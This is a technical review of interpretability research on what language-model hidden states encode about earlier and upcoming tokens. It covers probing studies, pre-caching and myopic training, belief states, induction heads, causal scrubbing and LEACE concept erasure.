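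## Reading earlier tokens and predicting upcoming ones from the same vector

In "The Space Needle is in", one probe at the token "le" might recover "Space" and another, trained in the same way, might recover "is". At that position, a left-to-right model has already processed "Space" but not "is". The score for an earlier token can therefore approach 100%, while the score for an upcoming token depends on how predictable that token is from the text so far.

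### The limit on upcoming tokens

Because the hidden state $h_t$ depends only on tokens 1 to $t$, it can't contain more information about any token than they do. For the token at offset $k$, this means

$$I(h_t;\,x_{t+k})\;\le\; I(x_{1:t};\,x_{t+k}) \;=\; H(x_{t+k})-H(x_{t+k}\mid x_{1:t})$$

The last term is the uncertainty that remains for a reader who knows the whole text so far. At zero and negative offsets it is zero, because the token is part of that text. At positive offsets it is usually larger, and no probe can on average be right more often than

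$$\mathbb{E}\big[\max_v P(x_{t+k}=v\mid x_{1:t})\big]$$

Suppose the text determines the next token at half of all positions and leaves ten equally likely candidates at the other half. A perfect probe would then predict the next token correctly 55% of the time.

The limit usually, but not always, falls with distance. In a list of random digits separated by commas, no model can predict the digit after a comma better than chance, but the token after that digit is always a comma.

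The limit is also different when the target is the model's own continuation instead of human-written text. If the model always picks its most probable token, the prompt determines the whole continuation. A probe could then in principle reach 100% accuracy at any offset, but it would have to reproduce everything the model computes in later steps. Several of the studies below use such targets.

### Future Lens

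In *Future Lens*, Pal, Sun and colleagues (2023) tested how well one hidden state of GPT-J-6B, which has 28 layers and vectors with 4,096 entries, predicts the tokens after the next one. They used positions in the Pile where the model predicts the next token correctly, so the text is easier to predict than average. The targets were the tokens that GPT-J itself generates from those positions. *Future Lens* counts from the next token, so its $N=1$ is offset +2.

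They compared three kinds of readout:

- **Linear maps.** One map goes from the hidden state straight to scores for the vocabulary. Another predicts the last-layer hidden state at the later position, which the model's own output matrix then turns into scores. Both trained on 100,000 tokens.
- **A fixed prompt.** They ran GPT-J on an unrelated phrase such as "Hello! Could you please tell me more about", replaced the hidden state at its last token with the one under study, and let the model continue.
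- **A learned prompt.** The procedure is the same, but ten trained vectors take the place of the phrase. They trained a separate set for each layer, on 10,000 of the tokens, to bring out the upcoming text.

The accuracy of more than 48% given in the abstract fits the learned prompt at offset +2, not a linear probe on the next token. Pal and colleagues list accuracies separately for short and long tokens at layer 14, where the learned prompt does best. The averages below weight each group's accuracy by its share of the 1,000 test positions.

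| Readout at layer 14 | Accuracy at offset +2 |
|---|---|
| Learned prompt | 49% |
| Linear map to the vocabulary | 25% |
| Linear map to the later hidden state | 25% |
| Fixed prompt | 20% |
| Bigram model | 20.1% |

The bigram model predicts each token from the one before it, using counts from 900,000 documents. It is a good baseline for the two prompt methods because they also give GPT-J the correct tokens between the transplanted state and the target. In "Madison Square Garden is located in New York City", GPT-J gets the state from "in" plus the token "New", and has to produce "York". Without the state, it would have only "New" and a prompt that is the same for every text, so it could do no better than the best bigram model. Roughly 29 of the learned prompt's 49 points must therefore come from the hidden state.

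At offset +3 the model receives two correct tokens, so the matching baseline would be a trigram model, and at +4 it would be a four-gram model. Receiving these correct tokens may explain why accuracy falls so slowly with distance. For multi-token names, the learned prompt scored 44%, 42% and 37% at offsets +2, +3 and +4.

The linear maps are given no such help, because their only input is the hidden state. Their 25% is also a low estimate, because the map to the vocabulary has about 206 million weights and was trained on only 100,000 examples.

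Accuracy depends strongly on how predictable the text is. At offset +2, the learned prompt was right 26% of the time when the model's confidence was below 30%, and 95% of the time when it was above 90%.

### A stored past can pass for a computed future

None of these scores shows that GPT-J had worked out the later tokens by layer 14. Suppose that the vector at "York" contains a copy of "New" from a previous-token head, next to the embedding of "York" itself. A linear probe for the next token gives "City" the score

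$$w_{\text{City}}\cdot h = w_{\text{City}}\cdot c_{\text{New}} + w_{\text{City}}\cdot e_{\text{York}} + \dots$$

If "City" often follows "New York" in the probe's training text, training makes both terms large. The probe then predicts "City" even if the model has computed nothing about what comes next. The association between the words is in the probe's weights, and the vector supplies only information about earlier tokens.

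The same problem is worse for the learned prompt, because its decoder is GPT-J itself. Even if the state from "in" contains little more than "Madison Square Garden", the remaining layers can still predict "York".

Measuring information more accurately would not help. Once the text so far is known, the hidden state adds nothing about the future:

$$I(h_t;\,x_{t+k}\mid x_{1:t})=0$$

Any information about upcoming tokens in a left-to-right model's hidden state is also in the earlier tokens. A useful test is whether a given kind of probe predicts the upcoming token more easily from the hidden state than from the earlier tokens.

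A suitable baseline gives the probe those tokens directly. Let $B_n$ be the embeddings of the last $n$ tokens joined end to end. The gain from the hidden state is then

$$\mathrm{Perf}([B_n;h])-\mathrm{Perf}([B_n;\mathbf 0])$$

which extends conditional probing from the current token to a longer stretch of text. The window has to cover at least as many tokens as the vector carries, or the gain will include copies from outside it.

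A linear probe on $B_n$ is still too weak because it can only add up the contributions of separate tokens, whereas an MLP may already have merged "New" and "York" into a representation of the city. That representation describes earlier tokens, but it would make "City" easier to predict, so it would look as if the model had already computed the upcoming token. A non-linear probe on $B_n$, or an n-gram model with counts from a large text corpus, can account for such combinations.

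| Baseline | What a gain over it rules out | Used by |
|---|---|---|
| Token frequencies | Guessing common tokens | *Where's the Plan?* |
| Bigram counts | Guessing from one neighbouring token | Pal and colleagues |
| Linear probe on the last $n$ embeddings | Adding up clues from those tokens | None of the studies in this section |
| Non-linear probe or n-gram counts for the last $n$ tokens | Guessing from combinations of those tokens | None of the studies in this section |

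#### Newer probes

Recent results suggest that on ordinary text, probes can predict only a few tokens ahead from a single vector. *Where's the Plan?* trained linear probes on Pile text continued by models from the Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 families. Accuracy fell steadily with distance, and at eight tokens ahead, no layer's probe did better than guessing from token frequencies. The training set was only 1,000 sequences, or roughly 100,000 tokens, so larger experiments might find a weak signal at that distance.

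*How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?* (2026) probed models as they wrote out their reasoning. The correct token was among the probe's top five predictions more than half the time for the next two tokens. The probe could predict further ahead only in tasks such as computing parity, where the written steps follow a regular pattern that an n-gram model might well predict too. *Internal Planning in Language Models* gave two-layer probes the hidden states from all layers and positions of a prompt, but still called the results inconclusive about planning.

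Rhyme seems to be an exception to this short range. In *Where's the Plan?*, models wrote the second line of rhyming couplets. Linear probes on the vector at the line break predicted that line's final word, on average eight tokens later, far better than they predicted ordinary text at the same distance. The line break's advantage over the first token of the new line grew with model size, from 0.11 in the smallest Gemma-3 model to 0.38 in the largest (27 billion parameters).

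But "fright" is an earlier token, and a probe can learn that "night" often rhymes with it. The paper raises the possibility that the line break may attend to the rhyme word and collect information that the model never uses later. Its curves make this plausible, because probes on the vector at the rhyme word already do well in early layers, where the vector mostly represents the word itself. A probe on the embedding of "fright" alone would show how much the line break adds.

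The paper then replaced the vector at the line break with one from a couplet with a different rhyme. In Gemma-3-27B, this switched the second line to the new rhyme in up to 63% of cases. In Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B, it had almost no effect, although the probes had also read the rhyme at the line break in those models.

Even in Gemma, the information comes largely from the rhyme word. Changing only what five attention heads carry from that word to the line break switched the rhyme in 57% of cases. The heads may carry the sound that the next line has to match before the model has chosen a word.

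### Decoding the next paragraph

Pochinkov, Volkova and colleagues (2025), in *Parascopes*, applied the same idea to whole paragraphs. They recorded the vectors of Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct at the blank line between two paragraphs and tried to reconstruct the following paragraph from them. Both of their methods use hidden states from several layers at that position, not just one.

Continuation ParaScope inserts the vectors from all layers into a copy of the model with an otherwise empty prompt, which then generates up to 128 tokens. TAE ParaScope trains a linear map from the vectors to the embedding space of SONAR, a separate model that compresses a text into 1,024 numbers and can decode them back into text. The table shows the average cosine similarity between the text embeddings of the reconstruction and the original paragraph.

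| Method | Similarity to the original |
|---|---|
| Empty prompt | 0.20 |
| Continuation ParaScope | 0.43 |
| Empty prompt plus the paragraph's first five tokens | 0.50 |
| TAE ParaScope | 0.55 |
| Model with the full preceding text | 0.82 |
| Original compressed and expanded by SONAR | 0.94 |

The vectors are thus about as useful as seeing the first five tokens of the paragraph. The methods recover topics better than details. A language model judged 76% of the TAE reconstructions to be in at least a related subject area, compared with 4% for an empty prompt. It judged that only 3% of them shared details with some supporting facts, compared with 15% for Continuation ParaScope and 79% for the model with the full text.

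A comparison with an empty prompt cannot show whether the topic of the reconstructed paragraph comes from the earlier text or from a prediction of the upcoming text. The vector at a blank line in an essay about volcanoes may encode only the essay's topic, from which a trained map can infer that the next paragraph will also be about volcanoes. A fairer baseline would train the same linear map on SONAR vectors of the preceding paragraphs. If this baseline reconstructed the next paragraph equally well, the hidden-state result would be evidence only that the model keeps track of its subject.

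Tests with a change of topic avoid part of this problem. Pochinkov and colleagues had Gemma-2-9B write about one topic and then another, and decoded the vectors around the break. Similarity to the second paragraph averaged 0.12 before the blank line, 0.48 at the blank line, and 0.65 after it. The vector at the blank line therefore reflects more than the current topic. But the prompt in a related experiment named both topics, for example house cleaning followed by monster trucks. If the prompts in this experiment did too, attention could have copied the second topic from the prompt at the switch.

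### Storing information for later positions

A model might still compute something in advance, and training gives it a reason to. In a left-to-right model, the prediction error at position $j$ depends on the hidden states at all earlier positions, because later heads attend to them. Gradients therefore flow back from each error into the computations at earlier positions. Wu, Morris and Levine (2024), in *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, write the total gradient as

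$$\nabla_\theta \ell=\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{j=i}^{n}\nabla_{\theta_i}\ell_j$$

where $\ell_j$ is the error at position $j$ and $\theta_i$ stands for the weights as used at position $i$. The terms with $j>i$ reward position $i$ for helping later positions.

Wu and colleagues distinguish two explanations for why a hidden state contains information about future tokens. In pre-caching, the model computes something at one position because later positions will need it, even if it doesn't help predict the next token. In the breadcrumbs explanation, the features that best predict the next token also happen to be useful later. To separate the two, they trained "myopic" models, deleting the gradient terms through which the loss at position $j$ affects the computation at an earlier position $i$ (those with $j>i$). Later positions can still attend to earlier ones, but training doesn't reward the earlier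 positions for being useful to them.

#### A task that requires pre-caching

In their artificial task, each position $n$ receives a random number $x_n$ and a marker $z_n$ that equals 1 with probability $p$. If the marker is 0, the correct output is $x_n$. If it is 1, the correct output is

$$\sum_{i=1}^{10}\sin(10\,x_{n-i})$$

A two-layer model can solve this easily if each position computes its own sine in the first layer, so that the second layer only has to add up ten of them. But no position uses its own sine, and with $p=0.01$, about 90% of the sines are not used by any position.

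The ordinary model learned to compute them anyway. At $p=0.01$ its error was 0.096, compared with 1.10 for the myopic model and 1.26 for a model that always outputs zero. Linear probes recovered the sine of the current number from the vector after the first layer.

This experiment also distinguishes what the model has computed from what it has stored about earlier tokens. For these inputs, the correlation between $x$ and $\sin(10x)$ is below $10^{-20}$, so a linear probe can't get the sine from a stored copy of $x$. If the probe recovers the sine, the model must have computed it. Few targets in natural language can be separated this clearly from the earlier tokens.

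#### Ordinary language

Wu and colleagues then trained the 124-million-parameter GPT-2 on 64-token web passages, using both ordinary and myopic training. They also trained a version that can't use earlier positions.

| Model | Prediction error (cross-entropy) |
|---|---|
| Ordinary | 3.28 |
| Myopic | 3.40 |
| No information from earlier positions | 5.33 |

Access to earlier positions lowers the error by 2.05, and the myopic model gets 1.93 of that, or 94%. So most of the information GPT-2 uses from earlier positions is present even without a reward for storing it. The myopic model does slightly better at the start of a text, where it can use all its computation to predict the next token, and falls behind as the text gets longer.

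Another model was used to test how much pre-caching worsens next-token prediction at the position where it happens. This model received its earlier hidden states from the trained ordinary model, so its own training could optimize only for predicting the next token. Its error was 3.26, only 0.02 lower than the ordinary model's.

Larger models seem to depend more on pre-caching. In the Pythia family, the gap between ordinary and myopic training grew with size from 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters. These models started from published weights produced by ordinary training, so the comparison measures how well they adapt to myopic training, not how they would have developed under it from the start. The experiment also used sequences of only 64 tokens, and current models are far larger than the largest one tested.

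The task also matters. When Wu and colleagues trained GPT-2-sized models to multiply a four-digit number by an eight-digit one, the ordinary model was right 99% of the time and the myopic one 26%.

It can be hard to tell from one example whether an intermediate result counts as pre-caching. *MicroLens* (2026) examines a question that requires a model to get from Dallas to Texas and then to the state's capital. At the position of "Dallas", "Texas" appears only late in a readout of the next token, but earlier in a readout that also covers what the position passes on to later tokens. The model needs Texas for the answer, but "Texas" is also a likely word soon after "Dallas", so it could be a breadcrumb rather than pre-caching.

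The same two explanations apply to copies of earlier tokens. The vector at "Wars" may contain "Star" because it helps to predict the next word, or because an attention head at a later position will use it. Comparing token probes on an ordinary model and a myopic one would show how much of the readable past is there for later positions. Some of it may serve neither purpose. Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn point out in *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* (2026) that all positions share the same weights, so a feature that is useful at some positions can also appear at others.

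### What a good predictor may forget

To predict well, a model needs to distinguish between two past texts only if they differ in what is likely to follow. In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) build on a mathematical theory of optimal prediction that makes this precise. They assume that the text is produced by a hidden process that moves between a few states. The best predictor keeps a belief state, which is a probability for each hidden state given the tokens so far. Two texts that lead to the same belief state have the same probabilities for future tokens, so one representation is enough for both.

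One of their examples is a process that repeats the pattern 0, 1, R, where R is a random 0 or 1. Call its states $S_0$, $S_1$ and $S_R$, after the token that comes next. A reader who starts in the middle doesn't know the state and gives each a probability of one third. After every token $x$, the belief $\eta$ changes to

$$\eta'=\frac{\eta\,T^{(x)}}{\eta\,T^{(x)}\mathbf 1}$$

where the matrix $T^{(x)}$ contains the probability of producing $x$ and moving from one state to another, and the denominator makes the new probabilities sum to one.

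Suppose the reader first sees 0. The process was either in $S_0$, which always produces 0, or in $S_R$, which produces 0 half the time. The reader now assigns probability 2/3 to $S_1$ and 1/3 to $S_0$. If the next token is 1, the process must have been in $S_1$, because $S_0$ never produces 1, so the reader knows for certain that it is now in $S_R$. The table continues this calculation for four texts.

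| Text so far | Belief in $S_0$, $S_1$, $S_R$ | Chance that the next token is 0 | Chance that the token after it is 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0100 | 0, 1, 0 | 0 | 1/2 |
| 0110 | 0, 1, 0 | 0 | 1/2 |
| 01 | 0, 0, 1 | 1/2 | 1 |
| 10 | 1/2, 1/2, 0 | 1/2 | 1/4 |

In the first two rows, the third token is the random one. The two texts have the same current token but different preceding tokens. Since the belief is the same, so is every prediction from here on. A model could remove the preceding token from the vector completely without increasing its prediction error, and a probe at offset −1 would then score no better than chance.

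The last two rows show the opposite case. The next token is equally uncertain after 01 and after 10, but the uncertainty about the token after that differs. A model that kept only its next-token probabilities at every layer would lose this distinction. A good predictor may therefore discard parts of the past that don't affect its next prediction, but it may have to keep some of them for later predictions.

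#### Belief states in trained models

Shai and colleagues trained four-layer transformers with 64-dimensional vectors on two other processes and used linear regression to look for the belief states. For one process, whose belief states form a fractal, they recovered the fractal from the last layer. In the other, many of the 36 belief states give the same probabilities for the next token and differ only for later ones. For this process, the regression failed on each layer alone, including the last, but worked on the vectors from all layers together.

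Distinctions that matter only for later tokens can disappear before the top layer, because no other position attends to the vector there.

The theory allows the vector to lose information about earlier tokens but doesn't require it. Nikolaou and colleagues' proof implies that a trained transformer almost surely gives 0100 and 0110 different vectors, though the difference may be too small to matter. A transformer also has less need to store a belief state at each position than a network that carries a single vector forward, because later heads can still read the original tokens at those tokens' positions.

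In natural language, two different wordings rarely have exactly the same likely continuations. A writer who has mentioned a "sofa" will probably call it a sofa again, so a perfect predictor couldn't treat the word as interchangeable with "couch". But the vector several positions later doesn't need to keep the exact word if a later attention head can read it from its original position. This may explain why accuracy at −2 and −3 can be low even though the exact words still matter.

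### From the input token to the next token

*Residual Connections and the Causal Shift* (Lys, Gripon and colleagues, 2026) measured at which layer a left-to-right model's vectors stop resembling the input token and start resembling the next one. The main test used Gemma-2-2B, which has the same matrix for input embeddings and output scores, so one readout can detect both tokens. At each of the model's 26 layers, the researchers multiplied the hidden state by this matrix and checked whether the input token or the actual next token was among the five highest-scoring tokens. Over 1,000 Wikipedia passages, the input token was in the top five more often until around layer 17, and the next token was after that. Similarity measures gave comparable curves for Llama-3.2-3B and Mistral-7B, though the change came at different depths.

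The change happens at different layers for different positions. In one passage, the vector at "chord" decodes to "chord" up to layer 9, mostly to the word "itself" in the layers after that, and to the next word, "into", from layer 18. The vector at "musical", the word before "chord", still decodes to "musical" at layer 20 and then to "instrument", a reasonable guess but not the actual next word. Many vectors in the middle layers decode to unrelated fragments of computer code.

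The middle layers may still contain one or both tokens despite those fragments, because a trained map can find tokens that the model's own output matrix misses. The maps that Lombardo and colleagues trained rank the model's eventual prediction first at some positions after one layer, and at about 35% of positions after roughly the first fifth of the network. In the last fifth, the models align that token with the output matrix. So the switch at layer 17 of Gemma-2-2B is probably a change in the dominant format, long after the prediction has begun to form.

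The same reasoning applies to the input token. In the Llama models, the probe curves for current and preceding tokens fall more gradually than they would if the switch happened at one layer.

In GPT-J, the learned prompt reads the next token best at the last layer, but it reads the token after that best around layer 14 of 28. Information about tokens beyond the next one therefore seems to fade towards the last layer, as information about earlier tokens often does.

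Lys and colleagues suspect that leftover information about the input token interferes with the prediction. They trained models with 150 million parameters in which a learned gate could weaken the old vector before a layer's output was added to it. The trained models weakened the vector mostly at the final layer, and scores on four text collections rose by 0.3 to 0.8 points. Some interference may therefore exist, but the gain is small, as one would expect if the vector has room for both tokens.

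## Whether the model uses the earlier tokens a probe can read

A probe that recovers "Space" from the vector at "le" doesn't show that the model uses that token. However, researchers have traced in detail one use of the token directly before the current one. It depends on induction heads, a type of attention head that helps the model continue text that repeats itself.

### Induction heads

Suppose a novel mentions "Dursley", which the tokenizer splits into "D", "urs" and "ley". When the name comes up again and the model reaches the second "urs", it can predict "ley" in two steps:

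1. At the first mention, a previous-token head copies information about "urs" into the vector at "ley".
2. At the second "urs", an induction head in a later layer attends to the position whose stored preceding token is "urs", which is the first "ley". It copies "ley" from there and so raises its probability as the next token.

*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage et al., 2022) defines induction heads by their behaviour on repeated sequences of random tokens, where knowledge of English can't help predict the next token.

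The second step works only if the induction head can read the stored token. Let $P$ be the OV matrix of the previous-token head. Leaving out everything else, the vector at the first "ley" is $e_{\text{ley}}+e_{\text{urs}}P$. The induction head multiplies this vector by its key matrix $W_K$ and compares the result with a query computed from the second "urs". With $W_{QK}=W_QW_K^{\top}$, the attention score contains the term

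$$e_{\text{urs}}\,W_{QK}\,(e_{\text{urs}}P)^{\top}$$

which has to be larger for matching tokens than for different ones. If $W_K$ did not read from the directions that $P$ writes to, the term would be zero for every pair.

A linear probe performs the same operation. The query supplies the weights $w_{\text{urs}}=e_{\text{urs}}W_{QK}$, and each earlier position $j$ gets the score $w_{\text{urs}}\cdot h_j$. A probe scores every vocabulary token at one position and picks the highest-scoring token, whereas an induction head scores one token at every earlier position and attends most to the highest-scoring position. The head can therefore work with a less distinct copy, because it only has to distinguish "urs" from the other tokens in the text.

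Musat and colleagues describe the same requirement for attention-only transformers trained on artificial induction tasks. In their theory, a later head's query and key weights contain a factor that inverts what earlier heads did to an embedding, so the head can compare the copy with the original. They prove that gradient descent preserves weights of this form, but they show only by experiment that training also leads other weights towards it.

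Continuing a repeated text does not prove that a model uses stored preceding tokens. Olsson and colleagues saw evidence of a second method in GPT-2, in which an earlier head finds the previous occurrence of the current token and copies its position vector. The induction head then shifts this position forward by one and attends to the token there, so this method does not need a copy of "urs" at "ley".

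Some induction heads match more than exact tokens. In a 40-layer model with 13 billion parameters, Olsson and colleagues found a head in layer 7 that follows repeated random tokens and also attends from a sentence in one language to the corresponding next word in another. To do this across languages, the head would have to match meanings, so a copy of the exact spelling would help little.

### Evidence that the stored token matters

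A single attention layer can't perform the two steps, because the score between two positions depends only on the vectors there, and without an earlier head the vector at "ley" contains nothing about "urs". Olsson and colleagues tested this explanation by changing the architecture. They let each head mix the key from the previous position into the current one:

$$k'_j=\sigma(\alpha)\,k_j+(1-\sigma(\alpha))\,k_{j-1}$$

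Here $\sigma(\alpha)$ is a number between 0 and 1 that the model learns for each head. The keys then contain information about the preceding token without needing an earlier head to supply it.

They measured in-context learning as the difference in prediction error between the 50th and the 500th token of a text. In ordinary models with at least two layers, this difference grew from less than 0.15 nats (the unit of cross-entropy with natural logarithms) to about 0.4 early in training, just as induction heads formed. One-layer models made this jump only with the altered keys, which also made it happen earlier in two-layer models. Ordinary one-layer models thus seem to have lacked information about the preceding token in their keys.

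Removing induction heads from trained models gives more direct evidence that models depend on them. In small attention-only models, nearly all in-context learning appears to come from these heads. The results for small models with MLPs are less conclusive, and Olsson and colleagues did not run this test on their larger models. In *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning*, Crosbie and Shutova (2024) removed a few induction heads from Llama-3-8B and InternLM2-20B, which lowered performance on abstract pattern tasks by up to about 32%. But removing a head also removes everything else it reads and writes, so these experiments don't isolate the effect of the stored token.

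*Causal scrubbing results on induction heads* comes closer to testing whether a model uses the earlier tokens a probe can read. It studies a two-layer attention-only model with eight heads per layer. At positions in web text where induction is likely to help, the model's average prediction error was 0.160. When its two induction heads received their input from an unrelated text, the error rose to 0.213. The researchers then restored selected parts of the correct input and measured how much of the 0.053 increase disappeared.

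The first row of the table tests the simplest version of the theory, in which the keys need only the preceding token, as copied by the previous-token head, and the queries and values need only the current token's embedding. The second row also includes what the other first-layer heads contribute through their average attention. The third adds more positions, giving both keys and queries the current token and the two before it.

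| Correct input to the induction heads | Keys | Queries | Values | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preceding token for keys, current token for queries and values | 79% | 51% | 90% | 35% |
| The same tokens, through all first-layer heads | 86% | 76% | 97% | 62% |
| Last three tokens for keys and queries | 91% | 87% | 97% | 76% |

Each of the first three columns restricts one input and leaves the other two intact. The 79% therefore means that the heads still work fairly well when their keys contain nothing from the actual text except the preceding token. The preceding token's own contribution may be smaller, because the baseline replaced all three inputs with unrelated text, and correct queries and values may recover some of the loss without correct keys. A run with only the keys replaced would provide the right zero point for measuring that contribution.

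The increase in the last row is evidence that the model also uses the token two places back. One explanation in the post is that the heads respond more strongly when two tokens match, as "D" and "urs" do in "Dursley". Smaller sets of positions captured less of the effect. The current token may also matter to the keys, for example because the heads ignore some kinds of token, so the older token may not account for the whole increase.

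### Erasing one token from the vector

Induction is only one possible use of earlier tokens. A more general test would remove the information about the token at one offset from a hidden state, run the rest of the model on the edited state, and measure how much the prediction error increases. Any edit can disturb the model, so the experiment needs a control that removes an equal number of random directions. If removing the token information increases the error more than the control does, the model probably uses some of what the edit removed.

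Deleting the directions that one trained probe uses is not enough, because another probe might find the token along different ones. *LEACE* (2023) gives a formula for an edit that defeats every linear classifier at once. It rests on a simple condition. No linear classifier can do better than a constant guess if and only if the average vector is the same for every class. Here a class consists of all positions with the same preceding token $v$, so the condition is

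$$\mathbb{E}[h_t\mid x_{t-1}=v]=\mathbb{E}[h_t]\quad\text{for every }v$$

One direction of the proof uses the fact that, for convex measures of error such as cross-entropy, a linear classifier's average error on a class is at least its error on that class's average vector. If all classes have the same average vector, the classifier gives the same output for each average, so always guessing that output is at least as good as using the classifier.

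To meet the condition, the method first rescales the vectors so that they vary equally in all directions and are uncorrelated. It then finds the subspace in which the class averages differ, undoes the rescaling for that part, and subtracts it:

$$r(h)=h-W^{+}\,\Pi\,W\,(h-\mathbb{E}[h])$$

$W$ is the rescaling, $W^{+}$ its pseudoinverse, and $\Pi$ the projection onto the subspace. Of all affine edits that meet the condition, this one changes the vectors least in mean squared distance.

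#### Applying it to the preceding token

A vocabulary has too many tokens to apply the edit directly. The averages of $k$ classes can differ along at most $k-1$ directions, and the edit removes those directions. Llama-2-7b has 32,000 tokens but only 4,096 dimensions, so the averages could differ along all 4,096, in which case the edit would replace every vector with the overall average. A workable test could distinguish 100 common preceding tokens and put all others in a single class, which would remove at most 100 directions.

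Erasing an earlier token can also damage information about the current token, because neighbouring tokens are correlated. Positions preceded by "United" often contain "States", so their average vector differs from that of other positions partly because of "States". Erasing "United" could then make the prediction worse even if the model never used the copy of "United". Fitting and testing the edit only at positions with the same current token would avoid this.

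Random directions may also be too weak a control. In 4,096 dimensions, 100 random directions contain about 2.4% of the variance on average, while the directions that separate common tokens could contain much more. A fairer control would match the size of the change as well as the number of directions.

A small increase in error could still have several explanations. The next layer's heads might copy the token from the previous position again. The LEACE paper addresses this by applying the edit at every layer, which it calls concept scrubbing. An MLP might also use information that no linear classifier can read. Suppose "Space" adds a vector $u$ in half of its occurrences and $-u$ in the other half, while other tokens add nothing. The average added vector is then the same for every token, but an MLP could still detect "Space" from the size of the component along $u$, regardless of its sign.

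### Readable quantities that the answer ignores

Darade and Thorat (2026), in *Represented Is Not Computed*, tested whether a transformer uses what probes find in a task with a known formula. The model receives a number $N$, a base $B$ and a digit position $D$, and has to output the corresponding digit of $N$ written in base $B$:

$$y=\left\lfloor \frac{N}{B^D}\right\rfloor \bmod B$$

For $N=100$, $B=16$ and $D=1$, the quotient is 6.25, so the answer is 06. Darade and Thorat trained three transformers with ten layers and vectors of 384 entries. The models averaged 99.83% accuracy on combinations of numbers and bases held out from training.

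The formula suggests that the model computes $B^D$, then the quotient, then the digit. Linear probes could read $B^D$ and the quotient, which fits this, but much of their accuracy comes from the architecture and the data. At the position of $D$, where the model has already received $N$ and $B$, the probes explained all the variation in $B^D$ and 96% of the variation in the quotient. A linear function of $N$, $B$ and $D$ explained only 25% and 50%, respectively. Probes on untrained copies of the networks also did well, in some cases nearly as well as after training.

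To find out what the answer depends on, Darade and Thorat replaced the keys and values that the output positions receive from the position of $D$, in every layer, with those from a donor prompt. They left the rest of the computation alone. If the output relied on the quotient at $D$, a donor prompt that differs only in $N$ should change the answer. In the example, a donor prompt with $N=200$ should push the answer from 06 towards 12.

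| Difference between the two prompts | Original answer kept | Answer of the other prompt given |
|---|---|---|
| Only $N$ | 100% | 0% |
| Only $B$ | 100% | 0% |
| Only $D$ | 0% | 99.84% |

The output positions thus get the digit position from $D$, and get $N$ and $B$ from elsewhere. A search for a smaller set of attention connections that still solves the task found the same division, with $N$, $B$ and $D$ reaching the output mostly by separate routes.

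In the order used for this test, only output positions follow $D$, so no other position could have used the quotient at $D$ to produce the answer. The model might still use that quotient as a backup but override it when it conflicts with the original digits of $N$. Repeating the replacement with the direct routes from $N$ blocked would test this. Darade and Thorat also leave open how the output positions combine the three inputs, so the model may compute a quotient at those positions. A language model may store information differently from a model trained on one arithmetic task.

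### Why training produces information with no immediate use

The copy of "urs" at "ley" may do little to predict the word after the first "Dursley". It becomes valuable when the name returns, perhaps hundreds of tokens later. Rofin and colleagues divide the training signal for such a feature into three parts:

$$\nabla_\theta L=\nabla_\theta L_{\text{direct}}+\nabla_\theta L_{\text{pre-cached}}+\nabla_\theta L_{\text{shared}}$$

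The direct part passes through the position's hidden state to its own next-token prediction. The pre-cached part passes through the same hidden state to predictions at later positions. The shared part bypasses this hidden state and affects the feature only through the weights all positions share.

One of Rofin and colleagues' artificial tasks closely resembles induction. A sequence begins with random tokens and continues with tokens that most often followed "A" in the first part. Knowing that the preceding token was "A" can't help the model predict a random token, but it needs this information to predict the second part. The researchers trained two-layer transformers with and without pre-caching. They also trained versions with separate weights for the two parts of the sequence, which prevents sharing between them.

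Linear probes for "the preceding token is A" did worst in the random part with neither pre-caching nor sharing. Allowing either one improved the probes, but no model learned the task without pre-caching, because training did not reward the first layer for storing what the second layer needed.

Rofin and colleagues then applied the same analysis to a transformer trained on Othello moves. Some squares do not affect which moves are legal next, yet linear probes still recovered their contents better than chance. They estimated how far each part of the training signal had moved a square's representation towards its final form. The table gives 95% confidence intervals. A positive value means the part helped to build the representation.

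| Part of the training signal | Squares that affect the next move | Squares that don't |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | 2.85 to 12.38 | −4.69 to 2.74 |
| Pre-cached | −1.99 to 0.66 | 0.55 to 3.05 |
| Shared | 4.80 to 12.48 | 2.93 to 9.91 |

For the squares that don't matter, the direct part has no clear effect, and the other two parts produce the representation. These squares are also harder to read than the useful ones, especially in deeper layers.

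This method requires retraining the model and following every update, which takes too much compute for large language models. For Gemma 2, Rofin and colleagues instead removed one feature at a time and divided the total change in later predictions by the change in the next prediction. Features with unusually high or low ratios were often related to code or other formal text. The same ratio could be useful in an erasure test. If erasing information about the preceding token mainly changed later predictions, the model would be storing that information mostly for other positions.

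Another series of small experiments tested whether unneeded features are entirely absent. The initial hypothesis was that a feature is readable only if the model needs it to predict the next token. The predicted results were made public before training began.

The first experiment used a six-layer transformer with two million parameters, trained on paths through 100,000 mazes. The next step depends on the current cell and the goal but not on the starting cell, so the starting cell should have been hard to read. The prediction was that a probe's accuracy would be at most 0.10 higher on the trained model than on an untrained one. Accuracy was about 0.20 on the trained model and about 0.05 on the untrained one, a gap of 0.152.

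The revised hypothesis was that attention carries distinctive input tokens forward whether or not the model needs them, but that the model doesn't compute quantities it doesn't need. Results from a model trained on web-server logs confirmed only the first half. The size category of a session's first request was readable, with a gap of 0.168. But the running count of large responses, which the model has to add up, was also readable, with a gap of 0.29, or 0.22 after correcting for position in the session. The correction was not in the original plan, but it matters because the count tends to grow as a session continues.

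These experiments used non-linear probes and very small models, and the features may have been useful after all. A model that can't fully solve a maze could benefit from knowing the starting cell, since paths tend to lead away from it. A session with many large responses may also be more likely to produce another large response. Rofin and colleagues' random tokens avoid this problem because no feature of the past can help predict them.
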